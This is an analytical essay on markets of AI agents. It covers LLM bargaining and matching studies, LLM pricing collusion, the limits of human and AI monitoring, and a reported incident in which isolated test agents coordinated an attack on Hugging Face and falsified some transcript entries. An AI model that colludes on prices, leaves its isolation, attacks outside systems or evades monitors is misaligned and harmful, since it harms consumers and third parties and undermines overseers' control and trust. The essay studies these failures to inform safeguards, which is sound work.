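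Trade is difficult because two traders rarely want exactly what the other has. Suppose Ana has bread and wants cheese, Ben has cheese and wants wine, and Carla has wine and wants bread. No two of them can make a swap that satisfies both. Ana could trade her bread for Carla's wine and then trade the wine for Ben's cheese, but she has to notice this option and accept wine she does not want. Three traders form three pairs, while twelve form 66 pairs and far more possible chains.

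Barter worked for very small groups, but the success rate fell below 50% once there were 8 to 12 agents. A central planner improved the results slightly. Imas and Krishnan also let agents issue IOUs, which could have circulated as money. The agents could explain in conversation why using IOUs this way would be a good idea, but they never did so. When the researchers introduced an exchange with money, every agent got what it wanted, and the number of messages grew only in proportion to the number of agents.

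The exchange provided both a currency and a central place to trade, where prices stayed fixed in at least one run. The planner's poor results suggest that a central place isn't enough without money, but the experiment doesn't show whether money would be enough without the exchange. Although the test was small and informal, it counts against the idea that easy conversation will lead agents to create good markets on their own, and it supports Tomašev and colleagues' view that people need to design the markets.

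### Rules instead of negotiation

Many important matches, such as those between pupils and schools, do not involve a price. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) compared free negotiation with formal matching rules in markets for jobs, high schools and nurseries. Five agents applied for five places, and everyone knew everyone else's preferences. The agents ran on GPT-5.2 without extended reasoning or on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

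There were no prices, so the researchers could not calculate a total surplus. Instead, they measured how often a match was stable, meaning that no applicant and employer would both prefer each other to the partners they had, and how often it was efficient, meaning that no applicant could do better without another doing worse. In one form of negotiation, the system paired agents at random each round, and in the other, applicants chose whom to talk to.

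Gale and Shapley's deferred acceptance method produced a stable match at least 86% of the time in every setting, while negotiation in random pairs did so at most 60% of the time. The best rule for efficiency was to let applicants choose in a random order, which reached at least 99%, compared with at most 46% for random pairs.

Negotiation went better when applicants could choose whom to talk to. It was usually still worse than deferred acceptance, but in three settings it produced stable matches at least 99% of the time. Top trading cycles, a rule that lets applicants exchange their priorities for places, is guaranteed to be efficient if applicants report their preferences honestly, but in some settings it was efficient less than half the time. A rule's mathematical guarantee therefore does not ensure that AI agents will follow the strategy it depends on.

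Hoshino and colleagues compared agents with people under two of the rules, and the agents were more honest under both. In an earlier experiment with people, only 45–55% reported their true preferences under deferred acceptance, even though lying couldn't help them. The agents' greater honesty supports Shahidi and colleagues' hope that agents will make better market rules practical. However, random choice is efficient for applicants partly because it ignores what employers want, so a high score doesn't always mean that both sides are satisfied.

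### When more information reduces the gains

Krier's agents could avoid the problem of private valuations by proving what a deal is worth to their users, but they might then find new reasons to disagree.

Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, tested this on ten models, including Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7. Either two copies of a model exchanged quantities of two goods, or six copies took part in an auction with three buyers and three sellers. The agents sometimes knew the others' exact values or costs, and sometimes only how these ranked. The table shows the share of the maximum surplus that some of the models achieved.

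| Market | Model | Rankings only | Exact values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange of goods | GPT-6 Sol | 98% | 91% |
| Exchange of goods | GPT-5.1 | 97% | 88% |
| Exchange of goods | Claude Sonnet 5 | 72% | 86% |
| Exchange of goods | GPT-6 Luna | 69% | 79% |
| Auction | GPT-5.1 | 99% | 91% |
| Auction | Claude Sonnet 5 | 94% | 92% |
| Auction | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |
| Auction | Claude Opus 5.5 | 95% | 64% |
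| Auction | Grok 4.7 | 97% | 62% |

In the auction, each trader named one price and could not revise it. Suppose a buyer values a good at €80, the seller's cost is €20, and both know this. The buyer may offer €30 because the seller would still profit, while the seller asks for €70 because the buyer would still gain. They don't trade, and €60 of surplus is lost. Roughly the same thing happened in the auction, whose rules matched the right buyers with the right sellers. These pairs could have obtained nearly all the possible gains, but many asked for too much and didn't trade.

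Agents exchanging goods could also reach a worse deal when they knew each other's exact values. In one market, two copies of Claude Sonnet 5 that knew only each other's rankings swapped two units for two and achieved the maximum surplus. When they knew the exact values, one copy gave one unit for two, which increased its own gain but reduced the total surplus to 75% of the maximum. Sonnet 5 still did better on average with exact values because it found better deals in other markets.

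Finding a good deal becomes harder as the number of goods increases. With ten goods instead of two, exact values helped nine of the ten models, and GPT-5.1's share of the possible surplus rose from 64% to 80%. Another solution is to give the exact values only to a mediator. A mediator that tried to maximise the total gain achieved nearly the best possible result. In a real market, agents would have to tell the mediator their true values, which is the difficulty behind the impossibility results on bargaining.

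### Who gets the gains?

Erdogan and colleagues also studied a buyer and a seller who negotiated the price of one good, with the same surplus from every deal. When both sides knew the exact values and could exchange only two messages, GPT-5.1 sellers kept 97% of the surplus if they made the offer and 0.4% if they received it. With six messages, these shares were 75% and 33%. Claude Opus 5.5 agents split the surplus almost equally after a longer conversation, but Grok 4.7 sellers who moved first still kept 99%.

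A platform could therefore shift nearly all the gains to one side by choosing who speaks first, without reducing the total surplus.

Sellers can also gain at buyers' expense by avoiding competition with one another. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested this with Q-learning, an older method in which a program tries different actions and learns which earn the most. They had several such programs repeatedly set prices in the same market. The programs consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price, although they could not communicate. If one cut its price, the others punished it with low prices for a while, then gradually returned to high ones.

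Q-learning was unlikely to be a threat in practice, because it needs long and costly training and competitors can easily exploit it. Language models have neither weakness, so *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) repeated the experiment with them.

### Two sellers that raise prices together

In Fish and colleagues' main experiment, two companies each used GPT-4 to set a price in 300 successive periods. The agents saw both prices after each period, but only their own sales and profits. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention cooperating, punishing a rival or avoiding a price war. The agents didn't know that their competitor was a computer.

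Prices settled above the competitive level in both versions of the experiment, which differed only in a few lines of the instructions. One version repeated that long-term profit mattered most, and the other mentioned that a lower price could increase sales. The version that stressed profit led to higher prices and near-monopoly profits.

The experiment's demand formula determines how large the harm can be. Each unit costs the sellers 1. They charge 1.473 if they compete and 1.925, or 31% more, if they act as a monopoly. The table shows the gains per period at these prices.

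| | Competitive price | Monopoly price |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers' gain | 71.5 | 32.7 |
| Sellers' gain | 44.6 | 67.5 |
| Total surplus | 116.1 | 100.2 |
| Share of the maximum surplus | 99% | 85% |

At the monopoly price, buyers lose more than half of their gain, but the market still achieves 85% of the maximum surplus. Two of the three models scored lower than that in the last round of Struski and colleagues' auction. Reporting only efficiency could therefore make a market look successful even though its sellers were exploiting its buyers.

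*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 and found weaker effects. When the instructions stressed profit, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price, but only about 5% ended above the monopoly price. When the instructions mentioned lower prices, only 29% of runs ended above the competitive price, and the average price was below it. Garra's results confirm that a few words can change the outcome, but they don't confirm that prices will be too high under both sets of instructions.

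Sellers can also avoid competition by dividing up the market. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) reports that agents did this when they decided how much of several products to supply.

### High prices without collusion

High prices do not prove that sellers are colluding, since an agent may charge too much because it is bad at finding the competitive price. Struski and colleagues point out that treating high prices as evidence of collusion assumes that independent agents would otherwise reach the competitive price. In their experiment, agents often did not, and the average price in GPT-5.4 mini's markets was above $2.00 in every round.

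Fish and colleagues found evidence that this is not the whole explanation. The agents wrote down their reasoning and plans. When the researchers returned an agent to an earlier period and replaced its notes with ones about avoiding a price war, it set substantially higher prices. The agents also tended to lower their prices after a competitor did, then gradually raise them again. This fits a pattern of rewards and punishments, although the agents may not have planned it as a joint strategy.

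Explicit agreements are easier to interpret. *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a simulated auction in which agents were told to maximise their profit and could use a chat channel. Models from every major developer used the channel to agree on minimum prices. One agent proposed that all sellers ask for 63 in the next round and that nobody undercut the others.

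There is less evidence from real markets. Fish and colleagues cite research by Adams and others, which found that companies that adopted AI pricing increased their markups faster. Collusion could explain this, but AI may also have helped each company judge what its own customers would pay.

### Which failures better models might cure

An agent that orders from the wrong restaurant or falls for a fake award harms its own user. Developers therefore have a reason to fix these mistakes, and more capable models should make fewer of them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted manipulation better than GPT-4o, which suggests this is already happening. But progress may be uneven, because both models accepted the first proposal 100% of the time in some tests.

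Only Erdogan and colleagues tested whether models from late 2026 find good trades. The best of these models obtained over 90% of the surplus in small markets when they knew how others' values ranked. This suggests that such models can usually recognise a good trade. It doesn't show whether they can find one among a hundred search results, because the markets had at most six traders and the agents did not have to search. Bansal and colleagues tested models released in 2024 and 2025, so their results may overstate the problem today.

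Market rules also affect how well a given model does. Gemini 3.1 Pro achieved 97% in Erdogan and colleagues' auction with rankings but 58% to 83% in Struski and colleagues' rounds. The two auctions differed in size and in the information agents had, so the comparison does not show what caused the gap. Still, it suggests that designers might recover some of the missing gains without a better model, for example by preventing agents from improving their offers by only a cent at a time.

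Greater capability is less likely to help when deals fail because agents demand too much. In the exchange of two goods, giving agents exact values reduced the surplus for GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, but increased it for GPT-6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Grok 4.3. Opus is Anthropic's larger line of models and Grok 4.7 is newer than Grok 4.3, so stronger models may be better at using information to take a larger share. The pattern isn't consistent, though. Opus 5.5 shared the gains fairly in longer price negotiations, and GPT-6 Sol obtained more of the possible surplus than Luna did, even with exact values.

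High prices are the failure most likely to persist, because they benefit the companies that use the agents. Fish and colleagues found that their results still held for GPT-5.2 at a high reasoning setting. They also cite research finding that human managers with stronger cognitive skills preferred to keep prices high, while those with weaker skills undercut competitors and earned less. If AI agents follow the same pattern, better models will raise prices further. So far, the evidence shows only that the problem persisted through one large improvement in capability, from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2. Garra found a weaker effect in DeepSeek-V3.1, even though it is also newer than GPT-4.

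## Can people oversee agents that deal at machine speed?

Companies benefit when their agents charge high prices, so someone else has to notice and stop this. The same goes for an agent that misleads its own user. The optimistic proposals therefore promise that people will stay in control. Tomašev and colleagues want markets that people can steer, Krier puts the law above every user's instructions, and Salib and Goldstein rely on people to detect agents that neglect their duties.

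Oversight is people's ability to see what agents do, understand it, and stop or correct it in time. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev and colleagues write that "real-time human oversight will often be impossible", because agents can make thousands of decisions in an instant. They mention the 2010 flash crash, a sudden market collapse that many attribute to automated trading. They conclude that people must set up safeguards beforehand, but also call for laws and technical systems that enable oversight. Both demands make sense only if people can oversee a market without watching every deal.

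### Before, during and after a deal

People can set rules beforehand, monitor agents while they trade, or audit the records afterwards. A household might, for example, forbid its agent to spend more than €200 on anything without approval. This rule works at any speed, because software can refuse a larger payment at once. But it does not stop the agent from making ten bad purchases of €150. Hadfield and Koh made the general point that nobody can write instructions for every contingency.

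Monitoring can catch some of what the rules leave out. If an agent usually buys three things a week and suddenly buys forty in a minute, a monitor can pause it. But the monitor has to act before the money is gone, and it may pause an agent that is buying forty tickets for a school trip.

Auditors have more time and can see patterns. They might compare a thousand purchases and find that the agent favours one seller. But an audit cannot retrieve a secret that the agent has given away. The AI testing organisation METR acknowledges that a full investigation of an agent's misbehaviour could take weeks or months, according to the technology news site The Decoder.

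### How many reviewers a market would need

Suppose one million agents each make 100 deals a day, or 100 million deals a day in total. If software flags 0.1% of them, people have 100,000 cases to review. At five minutes each, this takes about 8,330 hours, which is a day's work for about 1,040 full-time reviewers. The table shows how the number of reviewers changes with the share of deals flagged.

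| Share of deals flagged | Cases a day | Reviewers, working eight hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 104 |
| 0.1% | 100,000 | 1,042 |
| 1% | 1,000,000 | 10,417 |
| 100% | 100,000,000 | 1,041,667 |

Reviewing every deal would take more than one person per agent, so people might as well do the trading themselves. Reviewing a small share is affordable for all but the smallest trades. If a reviewer costs €200 a day, checking 0.1% of deals adds about a fifth of a cent to each deal's cost, and checking 1% adds about two cents.

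Deciding which deals to flag is harder. Suppose 1,000 of the 100 million deals are seriously harmful, and the software flags 90% of these and 0.1% of the harmless ones. Reviewers then receive 900 harmful deals along with about 100,000 harmless ones. Each reviewer handles 96 cases a day, and on average fewer than one of those cases is harmful. A reviewer who approves nearly everything may well approve a harmful deal when it comes. Stricter criteria would reduce false alarms but would usually miss more harmful deals.

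Five minutes is also enough only if the harm is visible in a single deal. When sellers keep prices high together, each sale may look normal.

Checking deals at random would avoid the need to choose which ones to review, but it would be slow to catch a cheating agent. If 104 reviewers checked 10,000 random deals a day, an agent that made 100 deals a day and cheated in all of them would have a 1% chance of being checked each day. On average, it could cheat for about 100 days before anyone looked at one of its deals.

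### Agents that watch other agents

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev and colleagues accept that agents may interact far too often for human overseers to follow, and propose that other AI systems do much of the monitoring. These systems could read every message, pass suspicious cases to people and sometimes stop an agent without waiting for a person. Before an agent was paid, "AI judges" would decide whether it had delivered the work it promised.

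The watcher may have the same flaws as the agents it watches. If both run on the same model, an invented award that fools a buyer's agent may fool the watcher too. Using another developer's model helps only if that model has different weaknesses. Most of the models Zeng and Rudzicz tested accepted unfair advantages, so models from different developers share some weaknesses.

The watcher may also share the interests of the agents it watches, or of their owner. A platform that earns a commission on every sale has little reason to install a watcher that warns buyers about overpriced goods. Agents could deceive a watcher or give it a reason to cooperate with them. Someone therefore has to check the watcher, and if another AI system does this, that system would need checking too.

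Tomašev and colleagues suggest that weaker AI systems may be able to oversee stronger ones, but say that researchers do not yet fully understand how safe this is. A weaker system is less likely to be a copy of the agent it oversees, but it may not understand what that agent is doing.

### Four layers of safeguards

*Distributional AGI Safety* is mainly about a danger that tests of individual agents could miss. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a single system that can do any task people routinely do. The paper suggests that this range of ability could first appear in a network of narrower agents that pass work to one another, and it calls such a network "patchwork AGI". People might not notice it at first, because no single agent would have the full range. Overseers would have to look for groups that regularly solve problems none of their members can solve alone, and for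 clusters of agents that keep exchanging unusually large amounts of information.

The paper proposes four layers of safeguards.

| Layer | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Market design | Set the rules and incentives for trading | Brakes that slow or halt trading when activity surges |
| Baseline agent safety | Keep unreliable agents out | A dependable way to interrupt every agent |
| Monitoring and oversight | Find new kinds of failure during trading | Trained human overseers who can intervene |
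| Regulation | Give outside authorities power over the market | Common international standards |

Circuit breakers would slow or stop agents in stages. If transactions rose suddenly, or one group captured an unusual share of resources, the agents involved might first face higher charges or a speed limit. In a serious case, all non-essential activity would stop until someone identified the cause.

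Interrupting an agent is harder when it has delegated work. If agent A has asked B for data and B has asked C to help, switching off A leaves B and C working. The system therefore has to track every task that A has passed on, directly or indirectly.

Tomašev and colleagues expect no single safeguard to be enough, but they argue that the layers would be robust together if their failures were "largely uncorrelated". Suppose each of the four layers misses 10% of harmful deals. If the layers fail independently, only one harmful deal in 10,000 gets past all of them. But if 1% of harmful deals exploit a weakness that all four share, at least one in 100 gets through.

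This condition may be hard to meet. The proposal uses AI systems as monitors, judges and mock attackers, and companies may build many of them on the same few base models. The paper calls for independent bodies to supply the judges and test them strictly, which would help. It also notes that agents may coordinate well because they are copies of one model. If the AI systems overseeing them were copies of that model too, the layers of oversight would tend to fail together.

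Human approval does not fully solve the problem either. The paper recommends that people check payments, code and outgoing messages before these affect the outside world. But it warns that a highly capable system might manipulate the reviewers or send them more cases than they could handle.

### What agents say and what they do

*COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested how well auditors can detect collusion within a team of agents that should be working towards one goal. Depending on the simulated workplace, the agents divide up software tasks, schedule meetings, or manage hospital patients and supplies.

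They define collusion as coordination by some members of the team, called a coalition, that steers the result away from the team's goal. If *F* is the team's score on that goal, a coalition counts as colluding when

*F*(normal result) − *F*(result with the coalition's choices) ≥ Δ,

where Δ is the smallest loss that the auditor counts. Suppose a team normally scores 100. Two members secretly agree to leave the hard tasks to the others, and the score drops to 85. The loss is 15, so this is collusion if Δ is 10. The formula measures the damage but not what the agents intended, so a misunderstanding between two honest agents could produce the same loss.

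In the main experiment, Nakamura and colleagues gave two randomly chosen agents a private channel without suggesting that they use it to collude. They tested 19 models with and without the channel. GPT-5.4 read the messages and rated them for collusion from 0 to 5. To judge the agents' actions, the researchers calculated how far each agent fell short of the best result it could have got by changing only its own choice. The coalition's advantage was the other agents' average shortfall minus its members' average shortfall.

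| Effect of adding a private channel | Average change | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of the messages for collusion | +0.51 | +0.35 to +0.71 |
| Coalition's advantage from its actions | +0.31 | −0.52 to +1.19 |

The agents' talk became more collusive, but the change in their actions was too small and variable to distinguish from chance. Nakamura and colleagues use the term "collusion on paper" for agents that plan to collude but then often act normally. The coalition's advantage increased in 11 of the 19 models, but about half would show some increase even if the channel had no effect. GPT-4.1 mini did show a significant increase over 50 pairs of runs. The researchers had picked this model because its first results were high, so they treat the finding as exploratory.

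The agents' messages also changed only modestly. In one example, an agent claimed a task that suited its skills and suggested that its partner take another to avoid duplicating work. Colleagues often say such things, so a monitor that flagged every such message would overwhelm the reviewers. A monitor that read only messages could also miss a coalition that gained an advantage without saying anything suspicious.

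AI watchers did fairly well in other respects. When three people rated 36 of the transcripts, GPT-5.4 agreed with their shared view about as well as one person agreed with the others. In another test, the researchers told a coalition to maximise its members' reward, and an AI monitor reported private deals to the whole team. The coalition's average advantage fell from 3.8 to 0.4. The monitor ran on the same model as the agents, so sharing a model does not always prevent a monitor from detecting collusion. But this monitor could read the whole private channel, and real colluders might use one it did not know about. A smaller model, GPT-5.4 nano, also gave lower collusion ratings than GPT-5.4, which is a concern for plans to have weak systems oversee strong ones.

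Most of the teams were copies of one model doing a single short task, and the auditors knew in advance which agents might collude. An overseer in an open market would first have to find the coalition among thousands of agents. In the hospital simulation, coalitions achieved their aims more reliably when they included the agent that controlled supplies, so watching such powerful agents most closely could help.

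### An attack that nobody ordered

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of several models. The agents were supposed to work in isolation from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test would score them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) refers to "dangerous actions that no human directed".

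The agents showed many of the abilities that Cooperative AI researchers hope for. They divided the work, traded expertise for help, and sometimes risked failing their own tasks to gain information for the group. But nobody had authorised the group or its aim. One agent recognised that it should not harm outside systems and paused, but when another agent told it to go ahead, it treated this as permission. Other agents refused to take part, and some argued against particular tactics, but this did not stop the attack. Good judgement in some agents is therefore not enough if the rest can carry on without them.

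All three kinds of oversight had gaps. The rule that agents should stay isolated failed. OpenAI had monitors that read models' reasoning but was not running them on these tests. An internal team had noticed unauthorised messages and internet access in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several such signs. A security alert led to an investigation on 19 July, eight days after the attack began.

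OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* makes a similar claim about the safeguards on its commercial products. If these claims are true, the incident is better evidence that companies neglect oversight than that oversight is impossible. But OpenAI made them after it knew what to look for, and METR's investigation did not cover the safeguards.

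OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is a false alarm. This is fast for people, but the million agents in the earlier example would make about two million deals in that time. The company eventually aims to have software shut down severe cases without waiting for anyone.

Five minutes per case looks optimistic compared with the audit, which took three investigators six days at OpenAI and roughly $400,000 worth of access to AI models. They had about 1,300 very long transcripts and had to leave much of the analysis to what METR calls "often-unreliable AI agents". Agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts, although the falsifications were small and easy to notice.

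### What one company's test cannot show

The agents all belonged to OpenAI, and most of the activity came from a single model. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, estimates that a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for about 5% of it. Many of the agents had tasks that may have been impossible, so they shared an interest in finding a way to cheat. The case is therefore close to one of pure common interest, where cooperation is easiest.

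Agents in a market have owners with competing interests, which could make large conspiracies rarer. If two travellers' agents agreed not to bid against each other, for example, the hotel's agent would have a reason to report them. But rival companies may rent the same model, and their agents may share an interest in high prices or in avoiding checks. The incident does not show whether a shared model or a shared interest would matter more.

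OpenAI also ran the tests with fewer safeguards than its products have. It later found that the standard ChatGPT setup could make its models over 100 times less likely to break into computer systems in the same kind of test. Agents sold to the public may therefore behave much better, though a company that runs its own agents may choose a different setup.

Oversight would also be harder if the agents had different owners. OpenAI could read its agents' private reasoning because it owned them. Greenblatt reports that these agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. A market regulator might see only messages and payments. Companies would have an incentive to keep their agents' reasoning secret, since it could reveal a customer's illness or the highest price a buyer would pay.

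### Records, delays and helpful agents

Optimists can reply that people who design the market well do not need to match the agents' speed. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a market of agents may be easier to govern than one very powerful system, because overseers can inspect dealings between agents more easily than the inner workings of a model.

Their proposal includes a permanent record of agents' deals and decisions, which agents could add to but not change. It would link each agent to a legal owner and help investigators trace harm back through a chain of agents. But the record would preserve any false entries agents made, and it would miss anything they said elsewhere. A fully public record would also expose users' private lives and could help sellers watch one another's prices, so access to the details might have to be limited to approved overseers.

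Slower settlement would give people time to use the record. Agents could agree on a hotel booking in a second, but the payment would become final only a day later. In the earlier example, about 1,040 reviewers could then check all 100,000 flagged deals before any money moved. A delay like this would do little harm when booking a holiday in August, but it would be useless for a taxi to hospital. It also wouldn't protect a secret that an agent reveals while negotiating.

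Small charges would also slow agents down. Tomašev and colleagues suggest tiny taxes on interactions between agents, though they warn of risks and downsides. A tax of a tenth of a cent per message would add €1 to a negotiation with 1,000 messages but only one cent to one with ten. The tax would discourage agents from flooding the market and leave overseers with less to read.

Agents could also help people review the remaining cases by summarising long exchanges, finding related deals and explaining why something looks suspicious. But reviewers would then depend on those summaries being accurate, and Pan and colleagues found that agents sometimes mislead even their own users. Reviewers would need access to the original record and time to check some summaries against it.

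A trial market could test all of this. Several companies would supply agents, and the organisers would secretly arrange some violations, including price-fixing, leaks of private information and attempts to fool the watchers. The agents would earn more if they escaped detection. Some watchers would run on the same models as the traders and others on different ones, to show whether they missed the same violations. If they mostly did, adding more watchers would help very little. The organisers would also vary the delay before payment and count how many harmful deals people stopped in time, how many good deals the delay prevented, and how often reviewers caught a false summary. The optimists' case would be much stronger if a fixed number of reviewers kept stopping most of the violations as the market grew and the agents improved.

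## How far can an agent economy be kept separate from the human one?

If overseers miss some failures, a boundary around the agent economy could still protect people who never chose to deal with it. Tomašev and colleagues hope for such insulation but recognise its limits. Agents that could affect nothing outside the boundary would be useless, but agents with unrestricted access to ordinary markets would spread their crashes and frauds to those markets. Designers must therefore choose which connections to allow and how tightly to control each one.

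### Five connections

| Channel | Example | What a boundary could control |
|---|---|---|
| Money | A user changes agent credits into euros | How much people exchange, and how fast |
| Goods | An agent orders 500 crates of milk | Which agents may order, and how much |
| Information | An agent's false claim about a bank reaches its customers | Access to private data, but not what people repeat |
| Jobs | A company replaces its bookkeepers with agents | Very little, short of banning the service |
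| Political influence | A company spends its agents' profits on lobbying | Very little, because the lobbying happens outside |

Money and goods are easiest to regulate because they pass through banks, payment companies and warehouses that can count and refuse them. Information is harder to hold back because anyone can copy it. Tomašev and colleagues suggest zero-knowledge proofs, which let an agent prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A buyer's agent could prove it has enough money for a purchase without disclosing its total budget, which the seller might use to raise the price.

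Some information has to cross the boundary for the market to be fair. For example, giving every person an equal allowance of credits requires proof that each account belongs to a different person. Tomašev and colleagues mention systems in which people already verified vouch for others, and systems that scan the iris. They treat this check as a deliberate, controlled opening in the boundary.

Job losses are different because the harm comes from the service working as intended. A bookkeeping agent that does good work at a tenth of the price benefits its customers and puts bookkeepers out of work. A boundary could protect those jobs only by denying customers the cheaper service. Tomašev and colleagues regard displaced jobs as a major danger of an open agent economy, but their remedies don't rely on a boundary. They recommend training people to work with agents and strengthening the safety net,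 for instance through a negative income tax, which pays people whose income falls below a threshold. They also cite evidence that retraining programmes have serious limits.

### How large a loss could reach people

Economists use the word contagion for a crisis that spreads from one market to another. Three numbers give a rough estimate of the damage:

cost to the human economy = agent economy's share of output × proportion of that share lost × pass-through

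Pass-through is the proportion of the loss that reaches people and businesses outside. Suppose a crash destroys 30% of the agent economy's output.

| Agent economy's share of all output | Pass-through | Cost to the human economy |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 0.3% of output |
| 5% | 80% | 1.2% |
| 40% | 20% | 2.4% |
| 40% | 80% | 9.6% |

A crash would be a nuisance while the agent economy is small but worse than most recessions once it is large, so a boundary that works well at first may later be far too weak. To keep the loss at 0.3% as the agent economy grew from 5% to 40% of output, designers would have to cut pass-through from 20% to 2.5%. Pass-through would probably rise instead, because more shops and hospitals would depend on agents for their supplies.

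As an agent economy grows, cutting it off from the human economy in an emergency also becomes more disruptive. Suspending an agent market for a day is an inconvenience if it handles 5% of food deliveries, but could empty the shelves if it handles 40%.

Losses can grow as they spread from the agent economy to the human one, but the formula only allows for them to shrink. If a crash among agents bankrupts a payment company, shops that have never used an agent may be unable to take payments, and the pass-through could exceed 100%.

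### A currency made for agents

One way to reduce pass-through is to give agents their own currency. Agents would pay one another in credits, and people could convert them into ordinary money only through a regulated exchange. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that people might oversee some of these conversions.

Suppose users hold 100 million credits worth €1 each, and the exchange pays out at most 2% of the outstanding credits a day. An error then makes thousands of agents misprice their services, and everyone wants to cash out. Without the limit, users could demand €100 million within minutes, and whoever backed the credits might have to sell other assets quickly to pay them. The limit keeps withdrawals to at most €2 million on the first day and less than €10 million over the first five days, which gives the organisers time to find the faulty agents and reverse some of their trades.

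The limit slows the loss but doesn't remove it. If the credits end up worth €0.70 each, their holders still lose €30 million. The limit can also cause new problems. A small business that planned to pay wages with its credits may fail because it can't exchange them in time. And users who know that only 2% can leave each day have a reason to exchange their credits at the first bad news, as depositors rush to withdraw their money when they fear a bank will close.

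Tomašev and colleagues also consider using several currencies, so that a crash in one market would not automatically spread to the others. A town could have separate credits for deliveries and for its energy grid. They draw on community currencies, which are local money that citizens, charities, companies and public bodies issue to encourage activities such as volunteering. One set of design principles they cite would ban or tightly limit exchanging such a currency for other money. Early studies suggest that community currencies can strengthen local ties, but also found obstacles to adoption. These studies are weak evidence about a currency for agents that trade across borders thousands of times a second.

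A currency that can't be exchanged for euros can still be useful if it buys something people want. For example, credits might buy access to a community's shared computing power. They would be useful to anyone with a task for an agent, but an agent couldn't use them to pay a hotel.

### Ways around the exchange

The limit applies only to trades that pass through the official exchange. Suppose one user wants to sell 1,000 credits and another wants to buy them at a discount. The first user's agent pays 1,000 credits to the second user's agent, supposedly for a report, and the second user sends the first €900 by bank transfer. The trade bypasses the exchange, and the record shows an ordinary purchase inside the agent economy.

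Such trades would also undermine the equal budgets that Tomašev and colleagues want. A rich user could pay a poor one €20 for a month's allowance of credits. Both might be pleased with the deal, but the rich user's agent could then outbid everyone else's.

Lending spreads losses into the human economy even faster. Suppose a company holds 100,000 credits worth €100,000, and a bank lends it €80,000 against them. If credits lose 30% of their value, the bank's security is worth €70,000. If the company then can't repay the loan, the bank loses €10,000, even if nobody has exchanged any credits. To contain a crash, a regulator would therefore have to control loans secured on credits, as well as insurance and bets on their price. Those contracts belong to the human economy, so the rules for the agent market would not cover them.

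A separate currency would still have some use, because secret trades require effort and trust and would probably move less money than an open exchange. But their volume would tend to rise in a crisis, when people most want to get out and the limit matters most.

### The flash crash of 2010

Tomašev and colleagues use the flash crash of 6 May 2010 as a warning about markets that move faster than people. Prices in American financial markets collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues analysed every trade that day in the E-mini, a contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulate American shares and futures, held the official inquiry, and MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reprints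 an edited summary of their report.

Investors were already nervous about European debt when, at 2:32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program was set to sell an amount equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The sale took about 20 minutes, while an earlier sale of this size, in which the company took price and time into account, had taken more than five hours.

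High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the first contracts. They normally don't hold many contracts for long, so they soon began to resell. In 14 seconds they traded over 27,000 contracts, mostly with one another, and ended up with only about 200 more than before, which the inquiry compares to a game of hot potato.

The extra trading caused the fund's program to sell faster just as real buyers were disappearing. If volume rose from 10,000 contracts a minute to 20,000, the program would increase its sales from 900 to 1,800, even if the rise came entirely from the same contracts changing hands repeatedly. Between 2:41 and 2:45, the E-mini fell by more than 5%.

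The fast traders had not malfunctioned, and their pattern of trading did not change when prices fell. Kirilenko and colleagues identified 16 such accounts, which together handled about a third of all trading on the three days before the crash. Their combined holdings never exceeded about 4,000 contracts, on the day of the crash or before it, so they could absorb an ordinary sale but not one of 75,000 contracts. In an earlier version of the paper, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that these traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it.

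When the E-mini contract became cheaper than the shares it represents, other traders bought the contract and sold the shares, which spread the fall to the stock market. Such trading is normally useful because it keeps the two prices in line.

### What stopped it

At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Traders could still place, change or cancel orders, but no trades took place. When trading resumed, the price stabilised and soon began to rise. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, credits the pause with starting the recovery. The company has an interest in saying so, but the inquiry also described such pauses as effective. Nobody can know from a single crash whether prices would have recovered without the pause.

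The pause covered only one market. In the share market, many firms' programs had switched off automatically because prices were moving too fast, and some firms withdrew completely. Each firm's decision was prudent, but together they left almost no buyers for some shares. Over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities were at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier, some at a cent and others at $100,000. The market-wide circuit breakers never tripped. After trading closed, the exchanges and the industry's regulator agreed to cancel these extreme trades.

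Regulators then introduced a trial rule that paused trading in an individual share for five minutes if its price had changed by 10% in the previous five. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017), in *‘Flash Crash’*, cite a later event of the same kind, a sudden surge in the market for American government bonds in October 2014.

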